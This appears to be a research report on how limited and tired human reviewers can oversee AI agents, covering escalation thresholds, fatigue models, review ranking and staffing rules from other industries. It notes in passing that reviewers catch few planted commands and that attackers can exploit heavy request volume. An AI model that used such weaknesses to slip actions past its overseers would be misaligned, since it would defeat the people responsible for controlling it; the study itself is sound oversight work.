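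Grogginess after waking, called sleep inertia, can impair people more than a night without sleep. University of Washington's *Sleep "Fog"* (2006) describes an experiment by Wertz, Wright and colleagues in which nine people slept about eight hours a night for three weeks, then moved into a sleep laboratory. There they added pairs of two-digit numbers at several points after waking, and again during a long period without sleep. They did worse just after waking than after 26 hours awake. The University of Colorado Boulder, where Wright worked, said the finding had implications for medical, safety and transport workers who have to perform critical tasks just after waking.

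*Effects of sleep inertia on decision making performance* tested people on a broader task than adding numbers. They made a series of decisions in three-minute trials of a firefighting simulation called Fire Chief. In the first three minutes after waking from deep sleep, they performed at 51% of their best level, compared with 65% after waking from REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. After deep sleep, they needed 12 minutes to recover.

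Estimates of how long sleep inertia lasts vary widely. A review of 70 studies for EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, found durations from zero to 35 minutes. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* cites studies in which effects lasted up to two hours. It also reports that people do worse if they wake from deep sleep, if they were already short of sleep, or if the call comes between about 3 and 5 a.m.

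Being woken at night does not impair every kind of judgement. *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* (2022) tested whether people woken at night rely more heavily on the first number they see, and found that they did not. It also describes an earlier experiment in which junior officers who woke early in the morning to a simulated crisis made markedly worse decisions than officers who woke normally and took the test by day. Approving an agent's request is probably more like the crisis, since the reviewer has to understand an unfamiliar situation and choose an action.

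The Sleep Research Society's *Fighting grogginess after sleep* (2023) advises people to wait at least 20 minutes after waking before making an important decision. An approval request can often wait that long, but if an agent is already deleting files, a person on the loop may have to act right after waking, when grogginess is worst.

### Engineers on call

Software companies have dealt with reduced staffing at night and at weekends for decades. When a service fails, a monitoring system sends an alert, or page, to the phone of the engineer on call. The main measures are time to acknowledge the page and time to resolve the failure, which ends when the service works again.

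Few figures have been published on how these times vary by hour, and they come mainly from companies that sell paging software. An organisation can learn more from its own logs by separating the time before each page is acknowledged from the time after. If only the first part is longer at night, the delay comes from waking people and getting them to a screen. If the second part is longer, the cause may be poor judgement, or the colleague who understands the system may be asleep. Harder incidents at night would also lengthen the second part, so the comparison should cover similar faults.

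Google's engineers set a maximum of two incidents per engineer in a 12-hour shift, according to *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book about how Google runs its services. They had found that an incident takes six hours on average, including finding the cause, repairing the damage, writing a report and fixing the underlying bugs, so two incidents fill a shift. They wanted a typical day to have no incidents.

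Two incidents a shift is far fewer than the 21 approval requests an hour that a reviewer could receive under the 70% limit, mostly because an incident takes much more work. An approval takes two minutes in the earlier example and doesn't require a written report. But if an approved action goes wrong, the reviewer may suddenly have an incident to handle. One six-hour incident takes as much time as 180 two-minute reviews, and a staffing plan that counts only approvals leaves no time for it.

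Google also limits engineers to a quarter of their time on call. Each service has a primary and a secondary engineer on call at all times, so a team in one location needs at least eight people. Where it can, Google splits a team between distant time zones so that each half covers the other's night. The book gives the health effects of night shifts as a reason, but the arrangement also means that the person who responds was already awake.

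Google's target for responding to a page about a critical service was typically five minutes. An engineer woken by a page who meets this target will start work well before the end of the 20-minute wait that the Sleep Research Society recommends after waking. The company's dashboard would show a prompt response, even though the engineer might be performing at little more than half their usual level.

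These limits are one company's working rules from ten years ago, not experimental results. Google could afford large teams in several time zones, but most organisations deploying agents cannot.

### When attackers strike

Cardiac arrests happen at the same rate all week because nobody chooses their timing, but ransomware attackers, who encrypt a victim's files and demand payment, can wait for an hour when no one is watching.

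In 2021 the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, warned companies about attacks at weekends and on holidays. They cited three from that year, including the Mother's Day weekend attack on Colonial Pipeline, which shut down a major fuel supply line. A few cases cannot show a pattern, and the broader figures come from security companies, which sell round-the-clock protection.

The best-known figure on the timing of ransomware attacks comes from Vanderlee's *They Come in the Night* (2020), which draws on incidents that the security company FireEye investigated from 2017 to 2019. Attackers launched the ransomware outside office hours in 76% of them. Most of the week lies outside office hours, so this figure is not clear evidence of careful timing.

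| Victim's local time | Share of the week | Share of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 30% | 24% |
| Weekdays, other hours | 42% | 49% |
| Weekends | 29% | 27% |

Even if attackers had picked their hours at random, 70% of attacks would have come outside office hours. Attacks per hour were about a third more frequent outside office hours than during them, and most frequent on weekday nights. Weekends had slightly fewer attacks than random timing would produce. The attackers' own working hours may also explain some of the pattern, since a gang in Moscow that stops work at 6 p.m. is stopping at 10 or 11 a.m. New York time.

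Staffing changes much more than the attack rate does. In a 2024 survey by Semperis, another security company, 85% of organisations said they reduced the staff of their security operations centres by as much as half at weekends and on holidays. There were about 17% more attacks per hour at weekends than in weekday office hours. As a rough estimate from the two sources combined, a centre with half its usual staff would face more than twice as many attacks per person on duty, mostly because of the smaller staff.

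Risk and staffing can therefore move in opposite directions.

### When agents work

Whether the same happens with AI agents depends on when they are active. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index, the first in its series of reports on Claude use to include hourly data, found that requests for help with business correspondence peaked slightly between 10 and 11 a.m. local time, and requests for recipes at 6 p.m. At weekends, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations to just under 50%, and Claude Code use shifted from backend architecture and fixing interfaces between programs towards agent design, automated trading and games.

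These patterns fit the working week, but they don't show when agents run. The hourly figures are shares of requests, not counts. The share of questions about sleep peaks at around 5 a.m., when few people are likely to be using Claude. If these questions made up 1% of 10,000 requests at noon and 3% of 1,000 requests at 5 a.m., their share would triple while their number fell from 100 to 30. The figures also cover only chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, and leave out Claude Code.

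Request times also don't show how long the agent then worked. This hardly matters for a chat reply or a typical turn in Claude Code, which takes less than a minute, but it matters a great deal for a task that someone starts just before bed, because the agent may keep working while they sleep.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a customer story on the website for Anthropic's Claude, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready for him in the morning. His team uses overnight agents to improve its driving software's scores, and the agents can measure their own progress on this kind of work. At Gusto, a business software company, unattended jobs compile daily notes from several programs. The vendor chose these examples, so they show that overnight runs happen but not how common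 they are.

The Nuro engineer had earlier built a tool in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At one action a minute, an agent would take 420 actions in seven hours and send about 42 requests. If it waited for each answer while the engineer slept, it would probably stop within about the first 15 minutes. Long overnight runs are therefore possible mainly where agents rarely need a person. Auto mode, which replaced the tool, has made such runs easier. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

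Agents that people start by hand are probably most active when those people are awake and at work. Scheduled and event-driven agents need not follow office hours, and one that worked evenly around the clock would do 76% of its work outside a 40-hour week. No public data show the combined activity of both kinds, so it is not known whether agents as a whole are busiest when people are present or absent.

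For oversight, the total amount of agent activity matters less than the amount per person on duty. The figures below are invented. They describe a company whose staff start most of its agents themselves, but which also runs scheduled agents that take 60 actions an hour, day and night.

| | Office hours (40 a week) | All other hours (128 a week) |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by agents that staff start | 9,000 | 1,000 |
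| Actions by scheduled agents | 2,400 | 7,680 |
| Actions per hour, both kinds | 285 | 68 |
| Overseers on duty | 5 | 1, on call |
| Actions per hour for each overseer | 57 | 68 |

Agent activity at this company falls by three-quarters outside office hours, but each overseer has about a fifth more activity to handle. The overseer on call at night may also be asleep.

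## Choosing which actions to send to a person when attention is limited

The overseer on call in the example above is responsible for 68 agent actions an hour. At two minutes each, she could review 21 before reaching the 70% limit, so more than two-thirds must either go ahead without her review or wait. The organisation needs a rule for choosing which actions she reviews.

Usually, a program gives each action a risk score, and the harness sends any action that scores at or above a threshold to a person and allows the rest. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends converting the threshold's error rates into an expected number of review requests. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, for example, people would have to review 10,000 of every million harmless actions.

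Each extra request to reviewers uses attention they may need for a later, more dangerous one. If they never tired, a low threshold for asking them would nearly always be right, because a missed disaster does far more harm than an unnecessary question.

### A reviewer who gets tired

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models this trade-off for a coding agent. Turan assembled 125 actions and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as forbidden. Turan made the set difficult by including commands that disguise what they do and harmless ones that look alarming, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest from 0 to 100.

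Each decision has a cost, which Turan chose:

| Label | Allow automatically | Send to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Forbidden | 50 | 1 |

These penalties strongly favour asking. Sending all 125 actions to a person incurs a total penalty of 73 points. A threshold that let through a single forbidden action would incur at least 80, even if it also allowed every safe action. With the language model's scores, the threshold with the lowest total penalty was zero, which sends everything to a person.

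That calculation assumes the person always decides correctly. Turan then lets the reviewer's reliability *r*, her chance of stopping a dangerous action, depend on *ℓ*, the number of requests she has received:

*r(ℓ) = max(rₘᵢₙ, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))*

*C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before she begins to tire. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum reliability, *rₘᵢₙ*, at 0.2. With *C* = 25, she makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one. Her chance of stopping a dangerous action is 60% at the 45th request and 20% from the 65th onwards.

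A dangerous action can get through if it scores below the threshold or if a tired reviewer approves it. Turan calculated what share of the 83 dangerous actions (those labelled as forbidden or needing approval) would get through at a range of thresholds.

| Reviewer's capacity, *C* | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
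|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For *C* = 25, the best policy sends her about 80 of the 125 actions. Sending all of them would let through about 47 dangerous actions instead of 35, because safe requests would tire her before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

The best escalation rate tires the reviewer, however. Even a reviewer who can handle only ten requests without tiring does best with about 80, because the harness allows every action it doesn't send her, and a tired reviewer who stops one dangerous action in five is better than no reviewer. If the harness held the other actions for the next shift instead, sending her fewer would be safer.

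Turan acknowledges that these results follow directly from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The curve is probably too generous, since Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of planted commands early in a session, slightly less than Turan's reviewer catches when most tired. The 64% rate is also a poor target for everyday work because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's study are dangerous. If only one in 200 were, the best rate would probably be much lower.

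The labels are one author's judgement. To estimate how much reviewers might disagree, Turan had a language model play three of them. The cautious one called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Real people might agree more or less.

Attackers can also exploit a heavy volume of requests, which is another reason to avoid unnecessary ones.

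### What a better score saves

Turan's threshold had to be so low partly because the scores poorly separated safe actions from dangerous ones. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much human work a better score can save. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system output a confidence level with its answer. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and a person would review the rest.

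Let *c* be the share of answers that go through automatically, *a* the accuracy of those answers, and *h* the share of the remaining cases that the person gets right. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

*R = c × a + (1 − c) × h*

Chatrath and colleagues assumed *h* was 90% because no people reviewed the cases. They chose each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half.

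On the cases used to choose the thresholds, GPT-5.4 alone was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 alone 72.5%. To show that the model and its human reviewers together were at least 76% reliable, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4.

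With a better score, reviewers can also make more mistakes and still meet the target. Sonnet 5's arrangement would still have met it if reviewers got only 68% of their cases right, while GPT-5.4's needed 81%.

Comparing systems at a single target can mislead, though. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet people had to review 61.9% of Qwen's cases to meet the target and only 33.9% of MiniMax's. Systems tend to state their confidence in a limited set of values, so a threshold can fall only between those values, and the nearest usable threshold for Qwen was much stricter than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five values, and the target could be met only by reviewing every case.

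Confidence is also less useful for deciding whether an action is safe, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may be very sure of what it is doing.

### Sharing cases among people and across a shift

Turan's model has one reviewer and a single threshold for the whole session. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) divides cases among several analysts, each with a workload limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how many cases a person has already handled. *Minimal Oversight* (Azevedo, 2026) calculates how long each step of a workflow can run before a person should check it.

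| Method | Inputs | Objective | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeCCaF, by Alves and colleagues | Past cases with one analyst's decision on each, the cost of each kind of error, and each analyst's current limit | The lowest expected cost of errors within the limits | Bank fraud alerts, with nine simulated analysts |
| FALCON, by Zhang and colleagues | The case, and the number of cases the person has already handled | The highest accuracy, with the person's workload between a minimum and a maximum | Four sets of images, with simulated experts |
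| Minimal Oversight, by Azevedo | The quality a workflow can reach, the quality required, its complexity and its rate of decline | The least oversight that still delivers the required quality | Simulations and one reconstructed software workflow |

DeCCaF first estimates how likely each analyst, and the AI classifier, is to judge each case correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, so a case may not go to whoever is best at it. Suppose Ana has a 95% chance of judging the first case correctly and a 90% chance on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. Ana is better at both, but if each can take only one, giving her the second case and Ben the first produces 1.8 correct decisions on average, compared with 1.55 if they swap.

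In the fraud tests, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. The limits apply only when the solver assigns cases, so a manager can enter tonight's staff without retraining anything. For an organisation whose staffing changes by the hour, this is more useful than the reduction in error costs.

Alves and colleagues also warn against training the classifier jointly with the rule that assigns cases. Joint training would make the classifier specialise in the cases the rule assigns to it and do worst on those assigned to people. Whenever people were absent, the classifier would have to decide those cases too.

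DeCCaF limits how many cases each analyst can take, but assumes that analysts judge the last case as well as the first. FALCON instead models fatigue with a curve in which accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. One of its simulated experts starts at 80% accuracy, peaks at 95% and declines towards 50%. The system learns by trial and error when to use the expert, and late in the session it may decide a hard case itself because the expert is too tired to help. At the same level of human involvement, FALCON was more accurate than earlier methods.

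FALCON would need changes before it could choose which actions to send to a person for approval. It maximises accuracy, so approving a disastrous deletion counts as no worse an error than refusing a harmless edit. In its model, every case adds the same amount to the person's workload, whether it takes ten seconds or ten minutes, and the person recovers only between sessions. When the person is tired, the AI decides instead, but an agent's harness could also hold the action until a rested person is available.

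FALCON and Turan's model both rely on an assumed shape for the fatigue curve. The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) instead tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right, so it can respond to a decline whatever its cause. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than a standard method that ignores time. The experts were simulated, but in the photograph tests their accuracy followed that of real annotators. Mou and colleagues found nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

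People who approve agents' requests rarely find out whether their decisions were right. Deliberately adding faulty requests would check some of those decisions, but a single shift would include too few of these checks to show that a reviewer is tired during that shift.

A single reliability figure can also hide which kind of mistake people make. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared (specificity) fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. This means they raised more false alarms, the opposite error from approving everything.

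### How long a step can run before a check

The methods above choose cases. Azevedo also works out when a person should next check a step that otherwise runs alone. Quality starts above the required level and declines as the work or its surroundings change. The average time until it becomes too low is the initial margin divided by the rate of decline:

*T = (Q − p − λH)/μ*

Here *Q* is the best quality the workflow can reach, *p* is the quality required and *μ* is the rate at which quality declines. *H* measures how unpredictable the workflow is, for example how many different routes an agent may choose, and *λ* is the quality lost for each unit of *H*. In the reconstructed software workflow, *Q* was 0.86, *p* was 0.75, *λH* was 0.046 and *μ* was 0.012, which gives a *T* of about 5.3 time units. A person should check each step at least once in every period *T*, so steps whose quality declines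 quickly get more attention.

An organisation should treat *T* as an upper limit. In Azevedo's simulations, the formula overestimated the time by about 20%. It also gives an average for a process that fluctuates, and quality in the underlying model falls below the required level before *T* more than half the time.

Azevedo also derives the smallest share of outputs that people must review. If an agent gets a share *s* of its outputs right and reviewers fix a share *k* of the mistakes they see, that minimum is

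*(p − s)/((1 − s)k)*

If the agent is right 55% of the time, reviewers fix 65% of the mistakes they review, and the organisation requires 80% of final outputs to be correct, people must review 85% of outputs. This assumes the reviewers' fix rate stays constant, but reviewing that much could well lower it. If it fell below 56%, even reviewing every output would not meet the requirement.

These calculations must use the quality of the agent's work before anyone corrects it. At one step in the software workflow, 62% of outputs were right before correction and 90% afterwards. A manager who saw only the 90% figure might cut the reviews that produced it. All the evidence for the formulas comes from Azevedo's own simulations and the reconstructed workflow, so the time of 5.3 units is an illustration of the method.

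### Ranking requests by the benefit of a review

Turan's results count all 83 dangerous actions equally, although the cost table makes missing a forbidden action ten times as bad as missing one that needs approval. If the reviewer with a capacity of 25 saw the 31 forbidden actions first, she would stop almost all of them, because she would only just have begun to tire. Turan proposes, as future work, choosing requests by the expected benefit of reviewing them. A simple version is

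*Benefit = P(harmful) × harm if it goes ahead × P(reviewer stops it, if harmful)*

Suppose 60 requests arrive during a shift, each takes the same time to review, and the reviewer can read only 20 carefully. The figures in this example are invented.

| Request | Number | Chance it is harmful | Harm if it goes ahead | Chance she stops it, if harmful | Benefit of each review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
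| Run a long generated script | 10 | 30% | 10 | 10% | 0.3 |
| Change a shared configuration file | 10 | 20% | 10 | 60% | 1.2 |
| Alter the production database | 10 | 10% | 50 | 70% | 3.5 |
| Email a customer | 10 | 5% | 20 | 80% | 0.8 |
| Install a package | 20 | 2% | 10 | 20% | 0.04 |

Ranking by risk alone sends her the scripts and the configuration changes. Ranking by benefit sends her the database changes and the configuration changes.

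| | By risk | By benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests she sees, on average | 5 | 3 |
| Harmful requests she stops | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Harm prevented | 15 | 47 |

The risk ranking sends her more of the harmful requests but prevents less than a third as much harm. A script is more likely to be harmful than a database change, but she can rarely tell a bad script from a good one by reading it.

Unreviewed scripts would still account for 30 of the 67 units of expected harm that remain under the benefit ranking. The harness could block the scripts or run them on an isolated copy of the system, or the agent could divide them into parts that a person can understand.

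Reading all 60 requests with the same care would prevent about 59 units of harm, so reading only the best 20 provides 80% of the benefit with a third of the reading. Skimming all 60 in the time she needs to read those 20 would prevent more harm only if it reduced her chance of stopping each harmful request by less than a fifth.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a similar ranking on answers from AI assistants. They calculated the value of reviewing each answer by multiplying the estimated risk that it was wrong by how easily someone could correct it and how much the error mattered, then dividing by the resources needed to review it. Half of the 720 answers were wrong, and there was capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk and by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But the risk ranking selected about 43 errors that the available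 evidence could correct, while the review-value ranking selected about 102. After those corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained uncorrected under the risk ranking and 72% under the review-value ranking.

Park and colleagues created the errors themselves and decided in advance how correctable each type was, so their ranking used better information than would be available in practice. It also left more of the serious errors unreviewed than the risk ranking did, because many of them were hard to correct. This would matter less for an agent's actions, since a reviewer who recognises that an action is harmful can refuse it without knowing how to fix it.

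*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) estimates the benefit of review more directly, by predicting how a human reader would respond to a case and how much that response would improve the decision. Review has little value if the reader's answer would not change what happens next, even when the model is very uncertain.

The chance that a reviewer will stop a harmful request is the hardest factor to estimate, because measuring it requires planting errors in each type of request. Rough estimates may be enough, though. In the example, scripts would displace configuration changes only if the reviewer could stop more than 40% of harmful scripts instead of 10%, and they could never displace database changes.

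Under a strict ranking, she would never review a package installation, so the organisation might not learn that its 2% estimate was wrong. It could reserve two of the 20 reviews for requests chosen at random. Giving up two configuration reviews would reduce the harm prevented by at most 2.4 units out of 47.

Agents can also limit how often they ask. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), agents limited to one, two or three interruptions used 73%, 52% and 36% less of the user's attention, respectively, than agents with no limit. A cap saves attention almost automatically, so its value depends on whether the agent keeps its questions for the decisions that matter most.

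Requests usually arrive one at a time, so the harness cannot rank all 60 in advance. It can send any request whose expected benefit exceeds a threshold, and raise the threshold when less attention is available. In the example, a threshold of 1 selects the same 20 requests. If a night reviewer could read only ten, a threshold of 2 would select just the database changes. The organisation would then have to either let agents change shared configuration files without review that night or pause low-priority agents until the load falls, an option that *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests.

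## Laws and practices that tie activity to the people on watch

Several other fields already pause or reduce work when too few people can supervise it. Some of their rules depend on the number of staff on duty, and others on the calendar or on how often things have gone wrong recently.

### Fewer flights for fewer controllers

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, so the number of flights an area can safely handle depends on how many controllers are at work. When a US facility has too few controllers to maintain normal service, it reports a "staffing trigger". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then delay departures so that fewer aircraft enter the affected area each hour.

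In autumn 2025 the FAA decided that such measures were no longer enough. The government had run out of approved funding, and controllers had been working without pay since 3 October. Many called out of work, and staffing triggers peaked at 81, according to Mahomet Daily, a local news site. The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) cited rising delays, tired controllers and worrying safety reports. It required airlines to cut their scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports.

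| From (November 2025) | Planned cut | Actual cut |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 4% | 4% |
| 11 November | 6% | 6% |
| 13 November | 8% | 6% |
| 14 November | 10% | 6% |
| 15 November | 10% | 3% |
| 17 November | 10% | None |

The FAA set the percentage on its safety team's advice, and the airlines chose which flights to cancel. A large airline risked a fine of up to $75,000 for every flight above its limit. Understaffed facilities could also stop providing less essential services, such as practice approaches and support for parachute jumps. Commercial space launches were allowed only at night.

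The cuts ended because the controllers came back. Triggers had fallen to four by 12 November, the last day of unpaid work. The cuts can explain little of that fall, because triggers depend mainly on how many controllers turn up. The FAA's *Cancellation of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025) reports a correlation between staffing and stress on the system, but does not report how much risk the cuts removed.

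The cuts were also too small to offset a serious staff shortage. Suppose controllers at one facility are normally busy 70% of the time, and one in five is absent. The rest are busy 87.5% of the time. Cutting flights by 10% brings this down to about 79%, but getting back to 70% would take a 20% cut. A uniform percentage cut is too strict for a fully staffed airport and too lenient for one with many absences.

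Airlines also need notice. The original order had them cancel flights seven days ahead. Its replacement, *Cancellation and Replacement of Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations* (2025), shortened this to four days and let the FAA change the percentage of flights to be cut by posting a notice on its website. But staffing can change from one shift to the next, so controllers still needed faster measures, such as delaying departures, to handle a given day's shortages.

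### A minimum crew for a reactor

US rules set a minimum crew for nuclear power stations, which cannot make up for a missing operator by reducing power slightly. The nuclear regulator, the NRC, introduced the current minimum in 1983 after the accident at Three Mile Island, and it applies day and night. A station with one running reactor needs two senior operators, who are licensed to direct others, and two operators. One senior operator must always be in the control room, with another licensed person at the controls. When the reactor is shut down, one senior operator and one operator are enough.

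If someone falls ill or fails to arrive, a station's licence commonly allows the reactor to keep running with less than the minimum crew for up to two hours, provided managers act immediately to fill the gap. A station that stays short for longer breaches its licence.

The rule also depends on people noticing the shortage. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes an incident at the Shearon Harris plant in November 1994. Both operators on shift left the control room while the reactor was at power, leaving a senior operator with three unlicensed trainees. After about four minutes, one trainee realised that nobody licensed was supervising him, and the senior operator paged an operator to come back. No harm followed, but the rule had been in force for a decade and did not prevent the lapse. It is hard to tell how many accidents the minimum has prevented,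 because it covers every station and serious accidents are rare.

More automation could justify smaller crews, and the NRC has a procedure for reviewing requests to go below the minimum crew size. Applicants must justify the exemption with a staffing plan and supporting analyses. Newer US federal regulations, published in the eCFR, take a similar approach for some reactors. They require applicants to show, through studies of how people work with the equipment, that the proposed crew is sufficient in every mode of operation. An organisation could ask for the same kind of evidence before letting one person oversee 20 agents overnight.

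### Watching while the algorithm trades

Trading algorithms resemble AI agents more closely, because they act on their own and much faster than a person can follow. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm to monitor all of its algorithmic trading in real time during the hours when it is sending orders to a market. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team independent of that trader must do this. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event that triggers them.

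The regulation gives no ratio of people to algorithms. It requires "a sufficient number of staff" with the necessary skills, and leaves the firm to work out the number. But several other requirements would suit agents well:

- The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.
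- The firm must plan for staff being unavailable, and test how its people reach one another outside trading hours.
- Once a year it must test its controls with twice the highest volume of messages from the previous six months.

The last of these prepares the firm for bursts.

The bank Citigroup arranged cover for absent staff on 2 May 2022, a public holiday in the UK but a trading day on other European exchanges, and still missed an emergency. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed 58 million into the field for units, which created an order worth $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked through it.

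The desk that normally monitored the algorithm was on leave that day and had handed over to another desk at 8:48 a.m. Eight minutes later, 284 alerts about oversized orders appeared within six seconds, and the person covering did not escalate them. Staff at the covering desk saw European share prices move and checked the news to find out why. They did not know their own firm was the cause. The trader spotted the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10, after the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. A separate risk team emailed a warning 20 minutes later.

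Automatic limits did more to contain the error than the people monitoring. They suspended orders worth $163 billion, and a limit on the total value of an order, which the bank's New York desk already had, would have stopped the entire order. The case shows that having a named person on duty is a poor measure of oversight capacity, though it does not prove that the usual desk would have caught the error. The regulator fined the bank £33.9 million for four years of weak trading controls, including this failure.

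In February, the EU's markets regulator issued guidance (ESMA, 2026) because national authorities had diverged in how they supervised these rules, on matters such as pre-trade controls and testing. The guidance also briefly covers the growing use of AI in trading.

### Software companies and the calendar

Software companies can often choose when to take a risk. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down randomly chosen servers to check that the streaming service keeps working. Netflix (2011) ran it in the middle of the business day, with engineers standing by, so that a later server failure at 3 a.m. on a Sunday would cause no noticeable disruption. IT Pro's *Netflix lets Chaos Monkey run riot on AWS virtual machines* gives the hours as 9 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays, or 30 of the week's 168 hours, and quotes the company's aim that engineers "will be alert and able to respond".

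By 2012 Netflix's Chaos Monkey program had shut down more than 65,000 servers. "Most of the time nobody notices, but we continue to find surprises," Netflix wrote, as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *As Promised, NetFlix Open Sources Chaos Monkey* (2012). Netflix has credited the program with quickly exposing many weaknesses, though there is no comparison with a similar company that did without it. Running the tests during the day limits the damage from each one, and what engineers learn makes the nights safer. An organisation could do the same with agents by trying a new permission on weekday mornings before allowing it overnight.

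Release freezes stop risky work when staff are away. GitLab's change policy halts changes to the company's live service during major holidays, staff gatherings and other periods when far fewer employees are available. One such freeze ran from 22 December 2025 to 5 January 2026. On one of the company's platforms, an automatic check fails during a freeze and stops the deployment, according to GitLab's *Production Change Lock*. Service owners are able to override the check, but under the strictest type of freeze, a senior director or their delegate must still approve any exemption.

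A freeze moves some of the risk to a time when more people are around to deal with it, but it also concentrates that risk. GitLab (2023) reported 100 to 200 changes a day, which it normally released in about five batches of 20 to 40. After a four-day lock, a single batch could contain 400 to 800 changes, and engineers would have far more to search through if something broke. GitLab therefore planned a few deployments during one long lock. *Good housekeeping for error budgets* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) reports that Google expects an unusual number of failures in the week after a freeze for Black Friday or New Year.

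Google's error budgets tie releases to recent reliability instead. A team agrees on a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly. Under the *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a service with that target and a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 of them. If it fails more, the team halts all releases except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service is back within its target. The chief technology officer settles disputes. The policy attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, so stopping changes should help, but it gives no before-and-after figures.

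How long a release freeze lasts depends on the period over which a team counts failures. If the budget resets every calendar month, a bad outage on day 1 stops releases for the whole month, while the same outage on day 28 stops them for a few days. Hilton and colleagues prefer a rolling 30-day period. They also suggest waiting until a fifth of the budget is available again before restarting releases, so that one small failure doesn't immediately bring back the freeze. Product managers may have a few "silver bullets" that let them release a critical feature during a freeze, but each use counts as a failure that the company has to investigate.

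An error budget doesn't show who is on duty, so a service can have plenty of budget left on Christmas Day, when nobody is there to repair it.

### What the law on AI requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Most coding agents and office assistants fall outside this category unless a company uses them for such a purpose.

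Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use.

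Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor how the system operates. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. That year, EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts.

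Neither article sets working hours, a minimum number of overseers or a maximum workload, and Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own resources for oversight. The requirement closest to a staffing rule is in Article 14 and applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, but the Act does not limit how many matches they may have to check in an hour.

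One could reasonably argue that a lone overseer with 500 requests a night lacks the "necessary support", or that such oversight isn't effective, but a court or regulator would then have to decide how many requests are too many. A provider could settle this sooner by stating a maximum load in its instructions, which Article 26 requires organisations to follow. The EU's trading regulation is much clearer about time. It requires staff to monitor during the hours when the firm is sending orders.

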